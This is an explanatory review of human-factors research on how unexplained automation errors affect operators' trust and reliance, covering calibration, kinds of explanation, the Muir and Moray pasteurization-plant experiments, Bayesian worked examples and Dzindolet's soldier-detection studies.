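# How unexplained system errors affect trust in automation, and what transparency does about it

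## Trust, reliance and the kinds of explanation

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, plant controllers, warehouse robots and current AI models. Most of these systems still have an operator, a person who uses or supervises the system and can accept, reject or override what it does. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long reported that operators often stop using a system after they watch it fail, even when it would still outperform them.

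Suppose an airport security officer checks bags with a program that marks those likely to hold a weapon. The program is a decision aid, meaning it recommends an answer and she decides. One morning it fails to mark a bag in which she can plainly see a knife. The bag may have been at a bad angle, or the program may routinely miss knives, but she has no way to find out. For the rest of the week she ignores the marks and judges every bag herself.

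Researchers make two claims that bear on her case. The first is that an unexplained error reduces trust in a system more than an explained one. In soldier-detection experiments, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003, *The role of trust in automation reliance*) found that people who saw an aid err came to distrust even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might err. The second claim is that transparency produces appropriate reliance, in which people follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Transparency here means that the operator has access to information about the system's state, reasoning, limits and past performance. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a good explanation might restore the officer's trust without making her any better at telling a sound mark from a bad one.

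### An attitude and a behaviour

Much of the later research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. The officer faces uncertainty because she doesn't know in advance what the program will do with every bag, and she is vulnerable because a missed weapon could do harm. Her trust may be based on how well the program performs, how it works or what its designers built it for.

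Reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she follows the mark. Lee and See relate trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so it guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system fully but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

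Not all researchers define trust as an attitude. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition many automation researchers also use, treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, point out that many questionnaires ask about both the attitude and the intention, so two studies of "trust" can measure different things.

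### What misplaced reliance costs

Suppose the officer and the program each judge the same 200 bags, and the program gets 20 wrong while the officer, working alone, gets 40 wrong. If she abandons the program after the missed knife, she makes 20 more errors than if she had followed it. Rejecting a system that does better than she would is underreliance, which older papers call disuse. If instead the program gets 40 wrong and the officer 20, she makes 20 more errors by following every mark than by working alone. This is overreliance, or misuse in the older papers.

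She therefore has to compare the program's reliability, the share of bags it judges correctly, with her own before she can decide what to do. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) base their account of operators' choices on this comparison. They add that operators never know either figure exactly and that people tend to overrate their own ability.

All-or-nothing reliance is also a crude policy. With the better program, if each bag needs a yes or a no and the program's errors are independent of the officer's, the 200 bags divide as follows.

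| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 144 | 16 |
| **Officer wrong** | 36 | 4 |

The officer and the machine disagree about 52 bags. She should defer to the machine on 36 and keep her own view on 16. If she always defers, she makes 20 errors (those 16 plus the 4 that both get wrong), and if she never does, she makes 40. If she picked the right side every time, she would make only 4, so appropriate reliance could prevent up to 16 more errors than always deferring to a good machine. A real operator can't be expected to choose perfectly, and in practice the operator and the machine will both misjudge hard bags, which leaves fewer disagreements where choosing the right side would help.

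### How closely trust follows capability

Lee and See use three terms to describe how trust can fail to match what a system can do. One is calibration, the overall match between the two. The program in the example is right nine times in ten. An officer who thinks it is little better than a coin toss trusts it too little, and one who thinks it never errs trusts it too much.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a software update raises the program's accuracy from 70% to 95% and the officer's trust hardly changes, her trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability has produced only a small change in trust.

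Trust has high functional specificity when an operator trusts one function or mode of a system and doubts another, and low functional specificity when the operator trusts the whole system to the same degree. Trust has high temporal specificity when it rises and falls with the system's capability from moment to moment, rather than reflecting only its long-run record.

The officer's trust may well lack specificity. If the program is good at detecting guns but poor at detecting knives, she is right to doubt it about knives but wrong to stop using it for guns. A single unexplained error gives her little basis for making that distinction. An explanation such as "It learned from very few pictures of knives" could reassure her and also help her decide which marks to discount and which to keep.

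### Three kinds of explanation

She could be given that sentence in training, before anything has gone wrong. It would then be an explanation of limits, which describes why a system can fail without referring to a particular error. The participants in *The role of trust in automation reliance* received this kind of explanation. They learned why the aid might err, which is different from learning why it had erred on a given picture.

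A failure explanation follows a particular error and states its cause. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), people assembled puzzles with a robot whose failures were planned. In one condition, after missing a piece, the robot said, "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object." An operator who hears this can consider whether the same cause is likely to recur.

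An output explanation gives reasons for every answer a system produces, whether the answer is right or wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it as text or images that relate parts of the input to the model's prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check this list against what she knows about flu, but the display doesn't flag errors, so she has to notice for herself if the reasons are bad.

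Operators also receive information that looks like an explanation but gives no reasons. A confidence score estimates how likely one answer is to be correct. It may help the officer decide which marks to double-check, but not what to look for. A reliability figure measures accuracy over a whole run of answers, as when Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of how much such a figure can leave out. A program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism scored 94% on examples held back for testing, but the output explanation for one post showed that the answer depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

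An apology expresses regret and need not mention a cause. *When Robots Say No* (2025) lists apologies, denials, promises and explanations as four separate strategies for trust repair, meaning attempts to restore trust after a failure. Experimenters often combine them. The puzzle robot of Tabatabaei and colleagues apologised whenever it named a cause, and for two of its three types of failure it also corrected the mistake. In another condition it apologised, said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problem. If people prefer the robot that names the cause to one that says nothing, the reason could be the explanation, the apology or the correction.

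"Transparency" is an even looser term. Stites and colleagues use it to mean telling some participants in advance about a bias that a simulated model really had. This information made no difference to trust ratings. It described how the model performed, so the result is weak evidence against the value of explaining outputs, or even of fully explaining why a system fails.

Studies of one kind of explanation are often cited as evidence for another. Ribeiro and colleagues, arguing for explanations of individual outputs, write that explanations can increase people's acceptance of automated systems, and cite the 2003 soldier-detection study. Participants in that study were told why an aid might err, but not the reasons for each answer. Later in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues cite the study again to support the claim that warning users when a system is likely to fail can raise trust. That claim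 is much closer to what the experiment did, though knowing when a system will fail is still not quite the same as knowing why it can.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that the most common instrument was a scale the experimenters had made up, often a single question about how far the person trusts the system. The most popular published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. Agreeing with its items about deception or harm lowers the score. Later work found the checklist less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers.

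Researchers measure reliance by observing behavior. They count how often people agree with the system, switch to its answer after first giving a different one, or delegate a task they could have done themselves. They also record when people take over from the system or check its work before accepting it.

These counts can include agreement that doesn't come from reliance. In the 200-bag example, an officer who never looks at the marks still agrees with the program on 148 bags, or 74%, because both are usually right. Many experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer, show them the advice and ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found this two-step procedure in 20.

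Even the switching rate can mislead, because two officers with the same rate can make very different numbers of errors. Two officers could each change their answer on 36 of the 52 disputed bags. If one switches on exactly the 36 where the program is right, that officer ends with 4 errors. If the other switches on all 16 where it is wrong and on only 20 of the 36 where it is right, that officer ends with 36 errors.

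A better measure separates the disagreements by who was right. Ten of the studies in the review report relative AI reliance. In the example, this is the share of the 36 bags where the program is right and the officer is wrong on which she accepts its answer. Nine report relative self-reliance, the share of the 16 bags where she is right and the program is wrong on which she keeps her own answer. An older practice, still common, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis note that this count cannot distinguish people misled by the advice from people who had already made the same mistake alone, as the officer does on the 4 bags that she and the program both get wrong.

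How much people rely on a system also doesn't always match how much they say they trust it. Kohn and colleagues observe that busy operators may follow a system because they lack time to check it, while high stakes can lead people to fall back on their own judgement. Someone who trusts a system may also not rely on it if she trusts herself more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance and found that the correlation across people was, on average, "quite low". In experiments that varied a system's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

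People can rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, describes students who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach.

A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that transparency produces appropriate reliance, and a rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the officer had been ignoring the program, and an explanation merely persuades her to follow every mark. Her errors fall from 40 to 20 with the better program, which makes the explanation look successful, but they rise from 20 to 40 with the worse one.

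## Why an unexplained error should cost more trust

How often a system will fail again, and in which cases, depends on what caused the error. An operator who doesn't know the cause has to guess, and if she is cautious, she may trust the system less in everything it does. Two accounts of trust in automation help explain this, and experiments with a simulated dairy plant tested parts of both.

### What operators infer from an error

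In papers from 1987 and 1994, the human factors researcher Bonnie Muir took a theory of trust between people, by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, and applied it to machines. Jieun Lee describes the theory's three elements in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Predictability is how consistently a machine acts in a given situation. Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole, rather than on particular components. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations its record doesn't cover. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in that order, as trust between people was thought to.

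When the airport security program misses a knife, the officer has direct evidence only about the program's predictability. The reason for the miss determines whether she should also lower her estimate of its dependability, or her faith in it on busier days and with new kinds of bag.

Later experiments have not supported the order that Muir proposed. In a 1996 paper, Muir and Moray found nearly the reverse, with faith best predicting trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment twice and found that dependability was the best predictor at almost every stage. Lee and See suggest that the three are kinds of evidence rather than stages, and that operators use whichever kind they have. For example, Muir and Moray's operators had high faith in the automation from the start because they had read a description of its purpose.

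Lee and See sort this evidence into three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). People also infer one basis from another. An operator who has watched a pump hold its target rate for a week may conclude that its control method is sound. If she understands the method, she can estimate how the pump will behave at a rate she has never tried. Lee and See argue that trust is more fragile when it has a single basis than when it has several.

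An operator who knows only a system's past performance cannot tell from an error which future cases resemble the one that went wrong. An explanation of the failure adds information about the system's process by linking the error to a condition, such as a worn part or a bad camera angle, that she can check for in the next case.

Operators seem to treat faults as evidence about process. In one of the dairy-plant experiments, they rated the system separately on each of the three bases. The plant's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, but whether there was a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings. Lee and See also cite work by Bisantz and Seong in which sabotage affected trust differently from a hardware or software failure, so people give some weight to the cause when they know it.

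### The pasteurization plant

The psychologist Neville Moray used the simulated plant in separate experiments with Muir and with John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review. In the version that Jieun Lee rebuilt, the operator pumps raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized. A valve sends cooler milk back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry. She can set the pump rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and she can switch between them at any time.

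After each run she rates her trust, and the computer records how long she left the pump on automatic, so the experimenters can introduce a fault and track separately how trust and reliance change from run to run.

In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray found that trust fell after both transient and continuing faults. When a transient fault ended, trust partly recovered over several trials. When a fault continued, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it, then began to recover even though the fault remained. The experiment can't separate the effect of understanding the fault from the effect of becoming more skilled at correcting for it.

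Lee and See offer one reason why trust didn't recover fully. An operator who takes manual control of a pump can't see how the automatic controller would have done, so she collects no evidence in its favour. Users of a decision aid, by contrast, can ignore its advice and still find out whether it was right. Drivers of automated cars may also get evidence in the car's favour after a failure. According to Jieun Lee's summary of Kraus (2019), *The more you know*, a driving-simulator study, drivers lost trust just after a failure required them to take over, but their trust rose as the car then drove without error.

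Lee and Moray also fitted an equation to the way trust changed over time. Lee and See describe it as a first-order process, in which a fault has its largest effect at once and a shrinking effect on later trials. A simplified version is

*T*ₜ = *T*ₜ₋₁ + *k*(*P*ₜ − *T*ₜ₋₁)

where *T*ₜ is trust after trial *t*, *P*ₜ is the trust that this trial would justify on its own, and *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust adjusts. Suppose trust stands at 8 out of 10, *k* is 0.4, and one faulty trial justifies only a 3. Trust drops to 6.0, and after three good trials it has risen to 6.8, 7.3 and then 7.6. If the fault continues instead, trust falls to 6.0, 4.8 and 4.1. A description of this kind captures the lag, which operators' ratings really did show. It has no term for the cause of a fault, however, so it treats a fault that the operator understands exactly like one that baffles her.

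### Trust and self-confidence

Trust only partly determined whether operators used the automatic controllers. Lee and Moray proposed that operators weigh their trust in a controller against their confidence in running the plant by hand. Operators with little trust and high self-confidence tend to take manual control, while those who doubt their own ability tend to leave the controller on.

In a much-quoted result from this work, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, a time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports the range as 60.9% to 86.5%. The model included self-confidence and a bias for each operator as well as trust, so the figure does not measure the effect of trust alone. The model was also autoregressive, meaning that it used operators' recent behavior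 to predict what they would do next. Some of its success therefore reflects habit, which Lee and See call inertia.

The model also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults, and the operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes towards automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley were less hopeful about prediction because so many factors interact and people differ so much. The two positions are compatible, because a model can fit a person's choices well once it includes that person's bias and still be of little use for predicting the choices of someone whose bias is unknown.

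Other results on trust and use are mixed. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust in the automation and use of it. In Jieun Lee's two replications, the correlation between trust and time on automatic was 0.31 in the first and a statistically insignificant 0.09 in the second. In sessions of the second replication where operators trusted the pump more than themselves, they left it on automatic 31% of the time and made about 19 manual adjustments, compared with 25% and about 45 adjustments when they trusted themselves more.

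An operator's self-confidence also affects how much harm an error does. Lee and See cite a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a city they knew, who could use their own knowledge instead. Explaining an error may change what an operator thinks of the machine, but it gives her no reason to think differently about her own skill.

Operators in the plant could also distrust a faulty automatic controller without losing any trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. This is easy when the parts are visibly separate, but the security officer can't see separate parts in the program.

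### Constant faults and unpredictable ones

If understanding a fault protects trust, a fault that operators can learn should damage trust less than one they can't, even if it is larger. Lee and See report this as a consistent finding. They cite Muir and Moray's experiments and later work by Moray and colleagues, in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error.

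Muir and Moray varied the accuracy of both the pump and its display. The pump could deliver exactly the rate the operator requested, or its output could have a constant or random error. The display could show the true rate or have either kind of error. Jieun Lee's version used a constant error of 10% above the requested rate and a random pump error with a standard deviation of 2%. An operator who knows that the pump always runs 10% fast can ask for 91 litres a second and get 100. She can't correct for a random error, even a much smaller one, because it changes from moment to moment.

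In the original experiment, trust was highest with no error, lower with a constant error and lowest with a random one, for both the pump and the display. Trust also grew as operators gained experience with a pump that was exact or had a constant error, but not with one whose error was random. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's output. Operators evidently judged how the machine worked as well as how much milk it produced.

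However, the experiment had only six operators, all male engineering students, and they ran the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time. Jieun Lee's replications support part of the result. In the second, which analysed data from ten engineering students, a random display error reduced trust in both the pump's control and its display, while a constant display error barely affected either.

| Display of the pump rate | Trust in the pump's control | Trust in the display |
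|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| Always 10% too high | 78.8 | 73.3 |
| Randomly wrong | 69.0 | 59.6 |

Errors in the pump itself made no reliable difference to overall trust in either replication. Average trust was slightly lower with the constant error than with the random one, the opposite of the original order. The constant error also harmed output more. Some operators may have missed the random error. After the first replication, nine of the twelve said they knew errors were present, but they couldn't describe how the errors differed. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Jieun Lee and colleagues as failed. For predictable faults, the record is better described as mixed, with support from the display errors but none from the pump errors.

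Operators in these studies had to discover a fault's pattern for themselves. Lee and See cite Victor Riley's 1994 work for the finding that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Knowing that a fault exists is closer to having an explanation, but it is not the same as knowing the cause. Relying on a faulty machine is also sensible only if the operator can correct for the fault or the machine still performs better than she does.

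### A worked example

Probability theory shows how an explanation could change what an operator should do. Suppose a guard monitors outdoor cameras with the help of a program that labels whether each image shows an intruder. Working alone, she judges 85% of images correctly, whatever the light.

Her belief about the program's reliability is a Beta(18, 2) distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution describes uncertainty about a rate. Here *a* and *b* act like counts of correct answers and errors, so each further correct answer adds 1 to *a* and each further error adds 1 to *b*. The mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so her best estimate is 18/20, or 0.90.

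The program now makes two errors, and nobody tells her why. Her belief becomes Beta(18, 4), and her estimate of the program's accuracy falls to 18/22, or about 0.82, which is below her own accuracy of 0.85. She has no reason to think the program is more accurate on some images than on others, so she should no longer follow it on any image.

Suppose instead that a technician tells her the program errs in low light but works normally in daylight, and that both errors happened in low light. If a tenth of the images come in low light, she can split her original belief in the same proportion, into Beta(16.2, 1.8) for daylight and Beta(1.8, 0.2) for low light. Both have a mean of 0.90. The two errors then lower only her estimate for low light.

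| | Belief | Estimated reliability | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the errors** | Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | Follow |
| **Two unexplained errors** | Beta(18, 4) | 0.82 | Override everywhere |
| **Explained: daylight** | Beta(16.2, 1.8) | 0.90 | Follow |
| **Explained: low light** | Beta(1.8, 2.2) | 0.45 | Override |

Over the next 200 images, 180 of them in daylight, she would expect to make 30 errors working alone. If she followed the program in daylight and overrode it in low light, she would expect 21. If the explanation merely reassured her and she followed the program everywhere, she would expect 29, so nearly all the benefit comes from knowing where to override it.

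She might have noticed herself that both errors happened in poor light. But images also differ in weather, distance, camera and many other ways. Suppose there are fifty such features, each present independently in a tenth of images and none of them related to errors. The chance that two errors share a particular feature is 1 in 100, but the chance that they share at least one of the fifty is about 40%. So she can't tell from two errors which shared feature matters. The technician may be able to identify it because he or she knows how the program works.

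### False and incomplete explanations

By the same reasoning, a false explanation is dangerous. Suppose the technician is wrong, and the program is now right only 75% of the time in any light. The guard goes on following it in daylight and makes about 48 errors in 200 images. Without the explanation, she would have worked alone and made 30.

The harm from the false explanation depends on whether she learns the right answers afterwards. If she finds out at once whether each daylight label was correct, her estimate will on average fall below 0.85 after about ten images, and by then the explanation will have caused roughly one extra error. If she rarely finds out, she may keep following the program for months.

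She can act on the technician's explanation without being sure it is true. She estimates that the program's reliability in daylight is about 0.90 if the explanation is true and about 0.82 if it is false. She does better to follow the program in daylight as long as she thinks the explanation is at least 39% likely to be true.

Even a true explanation can be useless. If the technician says only that the program has a software defect, the guard can't tell which images it affects, so her estimate should stay at 0.82 for all of them. If the explanation reassures her anyway and she resumes following the program, she should expect about 36 errors in 200 images instead of 30. If the technician had also repaired the defect, the two errors would be weak evidence about how the program will do on future images.

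Some true explanations should reduce trust further. If the technician had traced the errors to daylight, the guard's estimate for nine-tenths of her images would be 16.2/20, or 0.81, slightly lower than if she had heard no explanation. An unexplained error should reduce trust more than an explained one only when the explanation limits the problem to a small share of cases or shows that someone has fixed it. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

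### When losing trust is the right response

The guard who stops using the program after two unexplained errors has made no mistake in reasoning, but she has lost a useful aid because she lacked information. A finding of lower trust after unexplained errors therefore doesn't show that people are irrational unless they lost more trust than the errors warranted, or distrusted the system in cases they had good reason to think were unaffected.

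How much trust the guard should lose depends on her experience with the program. If she had started with Beta(180, 20), which has the same mean of 0.90 but represents ten times as much evidence, two errors would have lowered her estimate only to 0.89. She should then keep using the program, with or without an explanation. The stakes also matter. The example counts every error equally, but one missed intruder may be worse than many false alarms.

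The guard need not give up the program permanently either. Five correct labels in a row would bring her estimate from 0.82 back above 0.85, but she will see them only if she keeps looking at the labels after she stops following them.

Real operators don't follow this arithmetic. Lee and See regard calculations of expected gains and losses as a useful standard for what trust should be, but doubt that they describe how trust develops, because emotion and mental shortcuts play a large part. In the example, the order of successes and errors doesn't affect the final estimate. But in the studies Lee and See review, operators trusted a system less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improved, and their trust tended to reflect the system's worst behaviour. Operators who expect near-perfect automation, or who see it make an obvious mistake, may lose even more trust.

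People may also overestimate how well they would do without the automation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. If the guard is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 85% of the time, she gives up a program that is still slightly better than she is.

Operators also may not make much use of a cause when they know it. In a driving-simulator experiment, Jieun Lee compared failures caused by a known limitation of the car's automation with failures caused by a malfunction. Lee had predicted that drivers would regain trust only after the first kind. Lee concluded from the results that drivers responded more to the fact that a failure had happened in a risky situation than to what kind of failure it was.

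## How people react to errors in decision aids, with and without a reason

Someone using a decision aid can compare each of its answers with her own, so she may notice its errors more readily than a plant operator would. The claim that a reason for errors softens their effect rests most directly on experiments with this kind of aid, which Mary Dzindolet and colleagues ran with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma and published in 2003 as *The role of trust in automation reliance*. The 2003 experiments built on several earlier ones with the same task, which help explain why errors did so much damage.

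### Searching for a soldier

The research had a military purpose. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes two devices meant to stop soldiers from firing on their own side. A gunner sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target, and a returned signal identifies it as a friend. The devices help only if gunners rely on them when they should.

In the laboratory task, students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half the slides showed one soldier in some degree of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain. The soldiers ranged from easy to very hard to see. After each slide, the student decided whether a soldier had been there.

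The experimenters told students that the aid, a "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. It then displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there counted as equally serious mistakes.

### Expecting near perfection

In one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to predict how well their aid would do before they had seen it work. Half expected to receive answers from the contrast detector and half from a previous participant. The researchers warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, students predicted that the machine would make 14.19 errors in 200 slides (about 93% accuracy) and that the person would make 46.17 (about 77%).

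Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, reported three experiments with nearly 275 students. Students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, yet they were more likely to reject an automated aid that would have helped them. To explain this, the researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines perform almost without error. People expect humans to make mistakes, but a machine's error contradicts the schema, so they notice it, remember it and may conclude that something is wrong with the machine. If an aid makes 20 errors in 200 slides, a student who expected 14 would be disappointed, while one who expected 46 would be impressed.

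The task itself may also make an aid look worse than it is. If nobody tells a student the right answers, she can be sure the detector has made an error only on slides where she is sure of her own answer. She knows it is wrong when it displays "absent" and she plainly saw a soldier, but when it displays "present" and she saw nothing, she can't tell whether it caught a soldier she missed. She therefore gets clear evidence of the detector's errors and much less evidence of the times it could have saved her from a mistake.

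### Choosing between oneself and the aid

In their framework, Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments from 1999 in which students answered each slide and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. At the end, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. Every student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly picked slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer.

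Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% rejected an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Distrust explains only part of this. When students in one of the 1999 experiments wrote down their reasons, 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought they should be paid for their own work, including 17% of students with an automated aid and 44% of those with a human one. "It seems more 'fair' to me," one student wrote. There was also little money at stake. If a student is wrong on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, choosing her own answers costs her an average of 50 cents. She might well give that up to be paid for her own work, whatever she thinks of the aid.

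The framework that came out of these experiments has cognitive, social and motivational parts. The cognitive part is that people may use the aid's answer as a shortcut instead of examining the evidence. The social part includes how much people trust the aid compared with themselves, their wish to feel in control and their sense of obligation to do their own work. The motivational part is that people put in less effort when they feel the aid makes their own contribution unnecessary, and more when the outcome matters to them. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore expected underreliance to be the bigger problem in combat, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers described turning off their automated systems.

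In this framework, a reason for the aid's errors, or accurate feedback on its performance, could increase reliance by raising the operator's estimate of the aid relative to her estimate of herself. In a 2000 experiment, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that fewer students rejected a superior aid if they learned how well it was doing, whether after each slide, at the end, or both.

### Seeing the aid's answer first

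Students relied on the detector very differently when they saw its answer before giving their own. In this version, they knew the detector's reliability, which was 60%, 75% or 90%. Their error rate was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people overrely on an aid that answers first and underrely on one that answers second.

They attribute the overreliance to automation bias, a term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka for using a machine's answer instead of searching carefully for information. They also cite an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none.

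The two error rates show that the aid influenced students. If its mistakes were unrelated to how hard a slide was, students who ignored it would have done equally well whether it was right or wrong. But the rates don't show that students relied on it too much. If the same rates applied to the aid that was right 90% of the time, a student judging 200 slides would make about 23 errors on the 180 where the aid was right and about 5 on the 20 where it was wrong. These figures are rough because they treat the rates as simple proportions, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues derived them from signal detection theory. If the student had copied every answer, she would have made only 20 errors. She would therefore have relied on the aid too little, even though she made errors more often when it was wrong.

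With the 60% aid, the same rates give about 16 errors when it was right and 22 when it was wrong. Always copying the aid would have produced 80 errors, so the student resisted most of its bad advice. Students did not rely more on the more reliable aids, which suggests that they failed to adjust to what the experimenters had told them. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied how people use aids that are right 93% of the time. They note that operators often do worse than they would if they combined the aid's judgement with their own efficiently.

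The two procedures also differed in more than the order of the answers. The experimenters measured accuracy slide by slide when the aid answered first, but measured a single choice about payment when it answered second. A student might use the aid's answers as she goes along and still prefer to be paid for her own. Students who answered first had also committed to an answer before they learned that the aid's answer was different.

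People can also overrely on an aid because they are too busy to notice its errors, and errors they don't notice can't reduce their trust. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants carried out two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. They relied on the automation too much when its reliability was constant, whether that was 87.5% or 56.25%. They did better when its reliability changed every ten minutes, and participants who had only the monitoring task did not overrely on the automation.

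### Feedback, and a reason why the aid might err

*The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies of feedback and explanation. Students initially considered the contrast detector trustworthy, but they lost trust in even reliable versions once they saw them make errors.

The second study examined what students needed to know to rely on an aid that performed better than they did but not on one that performed worse. In a conference account, Dzindolet and Pierce reported that students did this only when they received continuous feedback and could not see the aid's errors.

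Hiding individual errors could improve students' judgement because a running score gives every error the same weight, whereas a student who sees individual errors may be struck by a few that look absurd. The score also includes the slides that the aid got right and she got wrong, which she couldn't have identified on her own. A score was enough because students only had to decide whether the aid was better than they were. To decide which of its answers to accept, they would have needed to know where it went wrong, so the result does not mean that operators should never see errors.

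In the third study, telling some students why the aid might err raised both their trust in it and their reliance on it. According to Dzindolet and Pierce, the increase was equal whether the aid was better or worse than the student. The 2003 abstract likewise reports that trust and reliance rose "even when the trust was unwarranted", but it gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large the increases were.

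The study therefore supports the claim that giving a reason for errors protects trust, but counts against the claim that it helps people tell a good aid from a bad one. Students with an inferior aid would have done better to stay suspicious.

One likely explanation is that people can know why a detector makes errors without knowing how often it makes them. A student who hears that shadows and bushes sometimes produce contrasts like those of a human figure could be using a detector that is wrong on 5% of slides or one that is wrong on 40%. The reason makes each error easier to excuse, but it doesn't help her decide whether the detector is better than she is. She might in principle doubt the word "present" whenever a slide has heavy shadows, but after seeing the slide for less than a second, she would have little chance to check.

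The students learned only why the aid might err, so the study can't show how people react to a failure explanation. People might learn from such an explanation which answers to doubt, as the guard with the camera program did.

The reason may have helped only because it led students to expect errors. The earlier experiments are some evidence against this, because those students had also heard that the aid was imperfect, yet they predicted very few errors and most later refused to be paid for its answers. A warning alone seems to do less than a reason, but confirming this would take one experiment that compares a warning, a reason and neither.

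### Errors on easy cases

Some errors reduce trust far more than others. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested whether people are especially put off by errors on tasks they find easy. Participants looked for targets on a screen with an automated aid, which missed targets only on difficult trials for some participants and missed easy-to-see targets for others.

Participants whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and did worse overall as a result. The results were similar in a second experiment, whether the aid missed an easy target or reported one that wasn't there.

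Judging an adviser's general competence by its performance on easy tasks works fairly well when the adviser is a person. Someone who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do long division. But the tasks that are hard for a machine aren't always the ones that are hard for people. A contrast detector might miss a soldier standing in the open on one slide because his uniform matches the grass, and still detect a soldier half hidden in dark trees on the next. A student who decides from the first slide that the detector is generally incompetent will wrongly expect it to fail on the second. An explanation of the detector's limits could correct her if it included what makes a slide hard for the detector.

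### How much trust one error costs

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how each error by a decision aid affected people's trust in it. Seventy-five participants studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 memory trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

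| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong recommendations lowered trust roughly three times as much as right ones raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance with only one or two failures. Yang and colleagues showed that it persists when as many as 12 of 40 recommendations are wrong.

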